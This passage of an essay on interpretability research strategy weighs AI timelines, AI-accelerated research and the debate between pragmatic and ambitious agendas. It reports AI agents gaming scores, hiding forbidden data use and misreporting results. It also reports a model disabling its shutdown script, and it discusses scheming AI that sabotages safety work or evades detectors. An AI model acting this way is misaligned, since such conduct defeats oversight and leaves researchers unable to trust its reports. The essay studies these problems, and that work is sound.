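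Forethought also rates the 2035 future 55–90% above the 2045 one, largely because it expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. One set of inputs for 2045 multiplies to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14, so the top of that range should probably be nearer 75%. The error hardly matters, because Forethought admits it could easily have ranked the two timelines the other way if it had made the estimates on a different day.

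More time would also let the people working on the problem build up money, staff and knowledge. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would leave it with two to six times the resources. Basic research can benefit from this growth, because later researchers can build on an early finding. But governments and other funders would also have more time to join in, so any one person's contribution might be less needed.

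For work against AI takeover, Forethought concludes that leverage is probably highest if AI R&D is fully automated within two to ten years. People who already know the field well and can start now should focus on the early part of that range, and funders, who need time to spend large sums well, on the later part. Timelines longer than ten years offer the most leverage only for work on making the future better once takeover has been avoided. Most interpretability research motivated by safety is work against takeover, so the reply supports the case for a ten-year interpretability project much more than for a 24-year one.

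Disagreements about leverage may matter less to slow research than disagreements about dates. In the bottom row of the first table, the five-year and 20-year medians are equally likely to be right. If effort does twice as much good under the five-year median, the 24-year project must be worth 4.8 times as much as the two-year one, up from 3.6. If effort does twice as much good under the 20-year median, the factor falls to 2.9. Leverage would have to differ much more than twofold to have the same effect as moving the median from 20 years to five.

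Forethought's note deliberately left aside how likely each timeline was, so METR's November findings change how much weight each timeline should get without refuting the note's argument. In *Updates from METR report*, written for Forethought's newsletter, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI R&D, and more moderately towards progress then continuing to accelerate until it reached superintelligence. If progress does accelerate this way, people would have less time to use half-finished research after AI R&D is automated, and *r* would be smaller.

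### A whole field and one researcher

A field has reason to pursue quick and slow projects at once because returns diminish as more people join a project. The first team to work on making probes reliable, for example, will probably achieve more than the tenth. Uncertainty about timelines is not enough reason by itself. If every additional researcher added the same amount to a project, the field should put everyone on the project with the highest expected value, however uncertain the forecast was.

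Suppose that slow research with a 24-year lag is worth five times as much as quick research with a two-year lag, and that each doubling of the people working on either one adds the same fraction of its value. Researchers are then best divided between the two in proportion to *V* × P(*T* > *L*). With a median timeline of five years, slow research should get about 19% of the researchers. It should get 70% with a median of 20 years, and 58% if the two medians are equally likely to be right. Different assumptions about diminishing returns would change these shares, but slow research would usually keep some people even on a short timeline.

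A researcher who compares the two kinds of project in isolation will choose the quick one, because with the five-year median its expected value is 0.76 and the slow one's is 0.18. If everyone reasons this way, nobody does slow research, even though almost a fifth of the field should. A better comparison is how much one more person would add to each kind of research, given what everyone else is already doing. When very few people do slow research, even someone with short timelines may do more good by joining them.

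People also differ in what they can contribute and when. An experienced engineer at an AI company can help with an audit next month. A student who needs five more years of training can contribute almost nothing if AI R&D is fully automated in 2027, so it makes sense for them to plan for longer timelines, however unlikely those seem. The two could agree on the probability of every timeline and still choose different work, so a person's choice of project is poor evidence of what they expect.

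A field also has to be careful about reacting to each new forecast. Fourteen years into a 24-year project, only ten years remain, and with a five-year median its chance of finishing in time has risen from 4% to 25%. A field that moved everyone to quick projects after one alarming report, then back after a quiet year, would lose much of that progress each time. Using the latest forecast to assign new researchers and money loses much less progress than using it to move teams already halfway through a project.

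## Can AI do decades of interpretability research in a few years?

The calculations so far assume that research continues at today's pace until transformative AI arrives. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, thinks this assumption is a misunderstanding of short timelines. People who expect transformative AI within a few years mostly expect it because they think AI will soon automate AI research. If they are right, Heimersheim argues, decades of research will fit into months or years, and some of it can be on interpretability. He expects interpretability to be about as easy to automate as other AI research, and possibly easier because it depends less on hardware, so the faster research would make up for the earlier deadline.

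Heimersheim meant new fundamental work, such as better theories of how a network computes with overlapping concepts. He did not include scaling up sparse autoencoders, and granted that some other kinds of safety work become more important when time is short.

The two effects cancel if AI speeds up AI development and interpretability research by the same factor. Suppose that, at today's pace, developers need *N* more years to build transformative AI and interpretability researchers need *L* more years to reach their goal. If AI makes both groups *k* times faster, they finish after *N*/*k* and *L*/*k* years. Interpretability comes first if *L* is smaller than *N*, whatever the value of *k*.

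But a timeline can also be short because little work is left. If developers need only three more years of work at today's pace and a theory of neural networks needs 24, the theory will be late however much AI speeds up both. Heimersheim's argument is a good reply to someone who thinks AI will speed through a great deal of remaining research, but not to someone who thinks a few more rounds of ordinary scaling will be enough.

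Nesov argued in April 2025 that unfinished human work can guide what future AI researchers pursue. This argument doesn't require people to finish interpretability research before AI researchers arrive. People will be able to hand over only the lines of research they can describe clearly, and how well they can direct an AI to extend a line of research depends on how well they already understand it. Nesov therefore thinks it can be important to clear up as much confusion as possible beforehand, even in subjects that are decades from any use.

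### How much research fits into two years?

Suppose people work for *A* years at today's pace and AI then speeds up the research for *w* years. Measured in years at today's pace, the total research done is

*A* + *kw*,

where *k* is the acceleration factor. AI probably won't speed up everything equally. If a share *q* of the work still goes at human pace and AI does the rest *s* times faster, work that used to take one year takes *q* + (1 − *q*)/*s* years, so

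*k* = 1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*)/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when only part of it is sped up.

Suppose three years of research at human pace are followed by two years in which AI works ten times faster. If AI can speed up everything, the total is 23 years of research, almost enough for the 24-year project in the previous section. If a fifth of the work stays at human pace, *k* falls from 10 to about 3.6 and the total is only about ten years. A fifth is one day in a working week, which a researcher could easily spend choosing experiments and making sense of the results.

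The table gives the total for other values, still with three ordinary years and two accelerated ones.

| Share of work that stays at human pace (*q*) | AI 3 times faster | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 23 years | 203 years |
| 5% | 8.5 | 17 | 37 |
| 20% | 7.3 | 10 | 13 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

If a share *q* of the work stays at human pace, the acceleration factor is at most 1/*q*, however fast the AI is. Finishing the 24-year project in this scenario requires a factor of 10.5, which is impossible if more than about 9.5% of the work stays at human pace. If that share is 20% and AI does the rest ten times faster than humans, making the AI another ten times faster adds about two and a half years' worth of research, while halving the human share adds almost three and a half.

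METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast in October 2026. That corresponds to *k* = 2, which would bring the total to seven years. Work would go twice as fast if AI did a little over half of it ten times faster and people did the rest as before. But METR's estimate was for AI development in general, and METR thought that AI accounted for most, but not all, of the acceleration.

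The formula leaves out two things that could matter a lot. The human share might shrink as AI learns to do more of what people do now. A company could also run thousands of agents in parallel, which would help much more if the field needs to try many ideas than if each step depends on the one before.

If interpretability speeds up less than AI development does, the two speed-ups don't cancel out as they do in Heimersheim's argument. For example, if AI development has 12 years of work left, an interpretability project has ten, and both go six times faster after three years, the project finishes four months before transformative AI arrives. If the project goes only 3.6 times faster, because a fifth of its work still needs people, it finishes more than five months after transformative AI arrives.

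### Who directs the work?

One reply to Heimersheim was that only the AIs would straightforwardly get decades of research time. People would struggle to understand what the AIs were developing and would depend on the AIs' advice about how to think about it. Small versions of this problem already exist. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated projects at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened.

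Someone also has to choose to spend computing power on the agenda. Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, argued that AI agents inside a company are unlikely to pursue research its leaders don't respect. Jurkovic therefore advised researchers with a slow agenda to build credibility, develop a widely accepted account of how the research would help, and get into a position to supervise AI agents. Projects that need a lot of engineering should wait until engineering is cheap. John Wentworth, who works on theoretical alignment research, thought company leaders would hardly matter. No company was far ahead of the others, so outsiders would be able to buy access to nearly the best models and direct them as they liked. He thought outsiders needed the skill to use those models well.

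Other commenters doubted that this access would last. Lucas Teixeira expected companies to keep more of their computing power for their own research once AI could do it. Thane Ruthenis added that a company might stop selling its best models if they became too useful for cyberattacks, and that a 90-day lag behind the leaders would matter much more if progress sped up. Wentworth answered that only one company needs to keep selling, and doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research at all.

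The evidence since then is mixed. Automated research on small models can be cheap enough for a university group, and one project described below cost about $18,000. But Anthropic's original policy for Claude Fable 5 shows that a company can sell access to a model and still weaken the model's help with building advanced AI. Lindsey (2026) also announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks, which it had pursued for years. People who still want full understanding therefore can't assume that a company will put thousands of agents on it.

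Another reply was that AIs might quickly reinvent whatever people had done. By the formula, AI with an acceleration factor of *k* needs *A*/*k* years to repeat *A* years of human work. Three years of human research would therefore save less than four months if *k* were 10, but ten months if it were 3.6. This makes early work worth more in the less optimistic case, where people remain a bottleneck. It could be worth more still if it helped people supervise the AIs or get useful research out of fairly weak ones.

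### Would the help come too late?

The most serious objection is that people may not be able to trust the AI's research, because AI may only become very useful for research at about the time it becomes dangerous. A commenter on Heimersheim's post worried that models might by then be scheming (covertly pursuing their own aims) and might deliberately do poor safety work. Haiku, a commenter on Nesov's essay, more bluntly called the AI that people hope will help them "misaligned and not trustworthy". This problem is close to circular for interpretability, since people would need to see inside the AI researchers to trust their findings about how to see inside AI.

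AI agents doing research could also mislead people without lying. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a programme of automated research that ends in an overall estimate of whether the next model is safe. The agents would have the same weights and training, and their studies would share methods and assumptions, so their mistakes would tend to coincide. Suppose three studies each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly finding a model safe. All three would be wrong one time in a thousand if their errors were independent, but one time in ten if the errors all came from the same flaw. Someone who wrongly assumed the errors were independent would be badly overconfident that the model was safe.

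*Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests using AI first for empirical work on evaluation, including ways to detect scheming. People could then use the results to judge research that is harder to check. This order is sensible, but it uses up some of the period of AI-accelerated research before the slow agenda begins.

Two commenters estimated the loss. The one who worried about scheming was tempted to give research that depends entirely on a massive speed-up about a third as much priority if timelines are under roughly three years as if they are over ten. Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, thought that short timelines probably make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Both figures are personal judgements, given without a calculation. For comparison, if AI gave no help, moving the median timeline from 20 years to five would cut the expected value of a 24-year project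 about twelvefold. A tenfold discount is nearly as severe, so anyone who adopts it should either expect little from automated research or, like Charbel-Raphaël, think that more urgent safety work would suffer.

### Research with a score to improve

Agents did best in 2026 on problems where a program could score their answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. A score of 1 meant that the strong model did as well as one trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents reached 0.97, beating the human researchers' result, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

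In August, a larger experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, and described the method in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate copy of Claude then checked the agent's code for rule-breaking. If the code passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and an evaluator scored the result. The agent could repeat this process for up to 48 hours.

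For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

For each fault, the team took the geometric mean of scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve just one of them. The team also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with flattery the lowest and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the user didn't want) the highest. They also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

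To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The agents overtook the best human ideas after about six hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. But the human ideas were a weak baseline, because the people couldn't test and revise them, while the agents tried more than 150 methods for most of the faults. Chen and colleagues think the result supports dividing the labour, with people building the benchmarks and refining what the agents find.

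In a part of the experiment that bears on Nesov's argument, some agents started from a human researcher's idea instead of choosing their own, and they did no better. This is mild evidence against the value of human direction, at least on short problems with a clear score. It doesn't show that earlier human work was useless, because all the agents began by reading the published literature. It is also a poor test of agendas that people have spent years trying to make sense of, because the ideas the agents were given took someone only a day.

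The agents also cheated sometimes, and the team caught and excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid their use of forbidden benchmark data. A rate that low is manageable when another program can read the code and repeat the measurement, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose these problems. They set aside other kinds of research as hard to supervise, including getting a model to reveal what it knows but does not say, which is one of the main things people want from interpretability.

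*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which a clear score was not enough for AI models to match a human-designed method. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent one in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Neither model had seen that method, and each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for slower training. It also seemed to copy techniques that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

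Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, even though their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Their write-ups hid most of this and made the methods sound newer than they were. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check everything carefully, and that kind of work keeps *q* high. Two newer models had probably read about the human method in training and still didn't fully match it, so both coming up with a good idea and carrying it out were difficult.

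The most likely reason the results differ is that Epoch AI's task required more invention. Chen's agents could try well over a hundred variations on published techniques, at half an hour each, on problems where the untrained models left plenty of room for improvement. Epoch AI asked for one new technique that would beat a strong existing one. Basic research in interpretability needs both kinds of work, but if the field is still missing a central idea, the Epoch result is more relevant. That result covers only one task, though, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

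### Open-ended research

When there is no score, someone who understands the problem has to judge the work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) persuaded the researchers behind two unpublished papers to give their research questions to an agent and then review its answers as they would conference papers. The agent couldn't look up the findings because the papers were not public. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus GPU time.

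Both questions were close to interpretability. One was about the structure of the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to tell when a model that makes predictions from tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data, and the agent looked for signs of this in the model's internal activity.

The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors still rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. But they found a few minor results interesting, and noted that the agents' first hypotheses were much like their own.

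The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a handful of internal signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that the model's internals held no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

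Giving up too early is a particular danger in slow research, because many important findings looked unpromising for years. Large numbers of AI agents could fill the literature with negative conclusions, stated confidently but drawn from experiments too small to support them. People might then drop a direction that deserved more time.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failings, so the problem was not limited to one model.

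A bigger experiment gave a similar impression. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote 936 studies in 12 weeks and reviewed one another's work. The agents had few new ideas, but they reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, and in the first laboratory 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

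Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of research to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored them again. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a strong and confident preference. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

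Some models released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5, did no better than guessing. With only 92 pairs, though, any score between about 40% and 60% could be luck, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement.

TASTE measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about which proposals are good. The researchers' first scores, before discussion and at all levels of confidence, agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which is very little time to form a considered opinion. If experienced people can barely agree on four-month projects, their views about which 24-year agenda to hand to AI also deserve some suspicion. Nesov's argument relies on those views being better than the AI's.

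All these studies used models that are already out of date. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI's own figures from November, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, suggest that progress is uneven. The company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. A project of several years contains many stretches of two to four hours, so this kind of help could raise *s* a good deal without changing *q*.

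### Agents that study neural networks

The most direct evidence comes from agents doing interpretability. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI agents a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained on a nine-billion-parameter model, and asked them to find the feature that best matched a given concept. There were 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings. An agent wrote its own test passages, for example some in Portuguese and some in English about Portuguese, and looked for features that responded only to the passages in Portuguese.

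The researchers used three measures to compare the feature each agent chose with one that experts had picked. Selectivity is the probability that the feature responds more strongly to a random text with the concept than to one without it, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100. The best agent scored 93 and the experts' features 99. To measure steering, the researchers added the feature's direction to the model's activity and had another model judge how far the output moved towards the concept. The best agent scored 31 and the experts' features 58. The third measure ranked how strongly the feature responds compared with the rest of the dictionary. Averaged over all three measures, the best agent scored 66 and the experts' features 86.

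The agents were therefore nearly as good as experts at finding a feature that is active at the right times, but much worse at finding one that changes what the model does. Tan and colleagues also report that agents often misread their own measurements, which is worrying if nobody has time to check their results. And this was an easy sort of interpretability, since people had already built the autoencoder, named the concept and picked out a good answer. The task didn't require a better idea of what the units of a network's computation are.

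Agents are difficult to test on harder interpretability tasks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an agent's explanations with those of human researchers on six published circuit analyses. It found serious problems with using agreement as the test, including that the agent may have read the published answer during training and that the human explanation may be incomplete. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes running the agent's code to see whether its results support its conclusions, instead of trusting the write-up. This catches an agent that claims more than it found, but it can't show that an explanation is correct, even if the explanation passed every experiment.

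### Why mathematics went faster

AI has recently done in mathematics what Heimersheim hopes it will do for interpretability. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the roughly 15,000-page human proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days. In December, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, with a five-page counterexample. OpenAI reports in its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* that the model has also helped solve long-standing open problems. The invariant subspace result involved invention, so the failures in Epoch AI's test don't show that current models are incapable of invention.

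Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its author. Once someone has stated a theorem correctly in a formal language, a computer can check proofs of it with almost no human work, so an AI agent can fail a thousand times and lose only computing time. Most questions in interpretability have no equivalent check, because an explanation that fits every known example can still be wrong.

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The difference between solving and understanding could matter more in interpretability than in mathematics. A theorem is still true, and people can use it, even if nobody understands its proof. But an account of a neural network that nobody understands is of little use to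 someone who wants to know what the network is doing.

How much AI can speed up interpretability research depends on what people want the research for. AI could make fast progress on tools such as a detector for one kind of misuse, because people can accept a method that no one understands as long as it works on new examples. But if people want to understand advanced AI well enough to decide whether to trust it, they have to do the understanding themselves, and speeding up the AI's own work won't remove the time that takes.

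Researchers could try to turn understanding into something a program can score, but the score may not measure understanding, as happened with sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's team spent months measuring reconstruction error, which didn't show whether the features could be trusted. Agents trying to reduce that error would have done so much faster, but they would have had no more reason than the team had to ask whether it was the right number to improve. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports the same problem in Arcadia Impact's projects, where agents often pursued the metric and missed the point of the task.

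ARC's test for small networks may be the most promising target, because it is hard to pass without real insight. A program can check an accuracy worked out from the weights against the measured one in moments, so agents could work on the 432-parameter network on which ARC failed without a person reading every attempt. But this works because a small network's accuracy is easy to measure. There is no such measurement of whether a powerful model would betray its users in a situation that hasn't arisen yet, and people most want near-complete understanding for questions of that sort.

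## Why do interpretability researchers choose different agendas?

In December 2025, interpretability researchers who knew one another's work well gave the field conflicting advice within nine days. On 1 December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team urged researchers to aim for partial understanding and test it on practical problems. On 5 December, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, argued that researchers should keep trying to understand networks completely. On 9 December, David Bau, who runs a university interpretability lab, defended research with no practical aim. They were looking at much the same results, and most of their disagreement would remain even if they knew when transformative AI will arrive.

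### Short feedback loops on any timeline

Google DeepMind's team aims for payoffs within ten years, but it gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years because it thinks those are the most important futures to influence. They are also easier to prepare for by experiment, because today's models are better stand-ins for AI that arrives soon. The team would prefer short feedback loops even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps and that researchers who frequently check their work get further for the same effort.

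The team's method follows from that belief. A researcher chooses an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are tested. The researcher then looks for a proxy task on a current model. Success at a good proxy task would change the researcher's mind about how close the North Star is. The task can be to understand something about a model. In one project, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it.

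The team also advises trying the simplest methods first, as it did when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. The model was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to let the shutdown happen. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion about which instruction took priority. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network. The explanation may not cover every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

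This method leaves limited room for curiosity. The team advises starting with something that resembles future systems in important ways, which usually rules out toy models and GPT-2 small. It tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and by then the researcher should look for a test that doesn't depend on interpretability's own concepts. For example, a steering vector that makes a model blackmail people more often is stronger evidence than a feature that seems to represent test awareness. A researcher who has no such test can extend the exploration once, for a fixed period. The team accepts that some research, such as developing new architectures, needs longer.

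One project the team supervised shows how research can begin with no particular task in mind and still lead to a test that could fail. Two researchers compared an ordinary language model with a version trained to reason, and noticed that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. The ordinary model could continue quite well from that point but was bad at identifying when to backtrack. To test this, the researchers let the ordinary model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

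The team wants some of the field to do basic science. It concedes that undirected exploration might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. Its advice is about what one more researcher should do. It expects the field to have too much curiosity-driven work already, because many researchers enjoy that work most. This judgement was about the field in 2025, and it gets weaker as more people take the advice. A year later Anthropic's team had also moved away from full understanding, so the case for one more pragmatic researcher is probably weaker now, at least inside a large company.

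### A debugger for neural networks

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives two reasons for wanting more than partial understanding. One is that fuller understanding would make faults much quicker to find. A programmer can hunt for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but each attempt gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger shows what the program is doing, and often reveals that several assumptions were wrong at once. Gao thinks that understanding a network's mechanisms would help in the same way, especially when several explanations fit the same behaviour. For example, a scheming model may act exactly like a well-behaved one for a long time.

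The debugger analogy makes the ambitious programme look a little more promising than it is. A debugger is useful because programmers gave the variables names and meanings when they wrote the program, but interpretability researchers have to discover what the variables are, which might take decades.

Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably be very different from current models, so knowledge that applies only to current models may become worthless. Researchers who know why a safety method works can tell which changes would break it. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

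This argument depends on timelines. Google DeepMind's team expects that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will be fairly similar to today's language models, so the methods would have to keep working through less change. On a longer timeline, both the methods and a detailed account of a present-day network would have to stay useful through more change. Gao answers that researchers would carry general lessons forward. For example, they might find the same patterns in many small models and use them to make their methods more efficient. A fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018, would also teach them a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

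### How would ambitious researchers know they were making progress?

Gao agrees with Google DeepMind that a field needs good feedback, and thinks ambitious interpretability already has it. One of his measures concerns the quality of features. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, and someone with only the explanation predicts its activity on new text. The researchers then put the predicted values into the network in place of the real ones. If *L* is the model's usual error in predicting text, *L*₀ its error with the feature removed, and *L*ₑ its error with the predicted values, one natural score is

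(*L*₀ − *L*ₑ) / (*L*₀ − *L*).

A perfect explanation scores 1, and an explanation no better than deleting the feature scores 0. If the error is usually 3.0, rises to 3.5 when the feature is deleted, and is 3.1 with the predicted values, the explanation scores 0.8.

Another measure tests whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour. Researchers freeze the rest of the network at average values, and the result depends on which average they use. If they average only over examples of the task, the frozen parts still carry information that all the examples share, such as the fact that a quotation mark is open. Gao and colleagues averaged over the model's whole training text, which removes most of this information. Causal scrubbing, an even stricter test, replaces activity inside the network with activity from other inputs that are equivalent under the explanation. If the explanation is correct, the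 model's performance should not change.

Gao admits that all of these measures have flaws, but says the flaws aren't what holds the field back, since existing methods still score zero on the strictest measures. He is more worried about incentives. A paper that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older paper that passed an easier one, so researchers have little reason to choose the stricter test.

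*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily researchers can fool themselves. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for chance, found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. Pragmatic researchers also risk accepting false explanations, since they rely heavily on probes.

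The two camps disagree about whether a useless explanation is worse than a wrong one. An accurate explanation can score well on Gao's measures even if nobody needs it. Google DeepMind would judge ambitious research by its results on tasks, so a useful method could do well even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects to conflating usefulness with accuracy. A tool that describes a model's activity in words, for example, could do well on a task while describing reasoning that the model isn't doing. Yogesh doesn't call pragmatic work useless, but thinks its practitioners should be honest about whether they are trying to understand the model or to improve a score.

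A more basic doubt is whether "full understanding" means anything achievable. One commenter on Gao's essay considered several definitions and found problems with all of them. If it means holding a complete explanation of a large model in one's head, no one could do it. It could instead mean answering one question at a time, with unlimited time for each. But to be certain of an answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturned it, so they would still have to work through all the detail. Making a strong argument without certainty is also hard, because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate and hide what the first part did. The commenter also asked why work with this weaker goal should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

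This is a good objection to the word "full", but a weaker objection to the research. The commenter likes most of the ambitious projects and wants the field to keep them, partly because they seem more likely to apply to very different AI systems. Christopher Potts, replying to other sceptics of the field, also thinks complexity is no reason to give up. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, while biologists study something harder and don't seem discouraged. That is a fair defence of ambition, though biologists have cured many diseases without a nearly complete account of a cell.

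A different commenter gave what I take to be the best safety argument for the ambitious programme, one that Gao's essay only touches on.

If developers use a detector to decide which models to keep or how to train them, they favour models that escape the detector, whether or not those models behave better. This limits how heavily developers can use any partial method. With a deeper understanding, they could correct the cause of a fault instead of suppressing the detector's signal. The commenter would call an agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. By that standard, research that looks very limited today can still be worth doing.

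Others doubt that any method will be reliable enough. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, and argues that methods that examine a model's internals are valuable among them because their errors differ from those of methods that examine only its behaviour.

### Can anyone foresee a breakthrough?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objects to choosing research by its expected use. Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) examined the proposed uses of interpretability and found nearly all of them inadequate. In a comment that year, Ngo replied that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before people knew what it was. To Ngo, interpretability seemed the best way to get a principled understanding of deep learning, and that was reason enough to do it. But Ngo agreed that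 too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

Commenting on Google DeepMind's essay two years later, Ngo went further and argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories, and a rule that plans must work within ten years would have made things worse. Ngo wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that people could recognise as successful before relying on it. Other work might also reduce the risk, but Ngo thinks that would take luck.

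Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from the incremental work that Ngo distrusts, so someone who thinks such work can succeed should lean towards it. Shah expects it to reduce the risk substantially overall, while Ngo is unsure whether much of it helps or harms. Shah also found it odd that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%, because many ordinary improvements should be able to shift an outcome that uncertain.

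Ngo is right that people are bad at foreseeing uses, as the history of CRISPR before 2005 suggests. But the examples of Newton and Darwin are as subject to survivorship bias as those of the laser and CRISPR. They show that a great discovery doesn't need a foreseeable use, but they don't show that research without one is a good bet. Also, if nobody can tell which research will matter, there is no reason to prefer interpretability to any other open question, yet Ngo clearly does prefer it.

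David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) uses the example of Galileo's telescope. Venetian craftsmen had turned fine glass into spectacles, and in 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker combined lenses into a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the next year, built his own and improved its magnification from three times to about twenty. The Venetian senate saw its military value and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where, Bau writes, there was no practical reason to look, and found craters on the Moon and moons around Jupiter.

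A reader named Davi objected that this made Galileo sound idly curious, when he had been struggling with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the essay to explain that Galileo already found Copernicus's theory compelling. The corrected story supports a more modest conclusion, that curiosity works well when it is directed at an important question. The spectacle-makers also get some of the credit in this version, because without their practical trade Galileo would have had no telescope.

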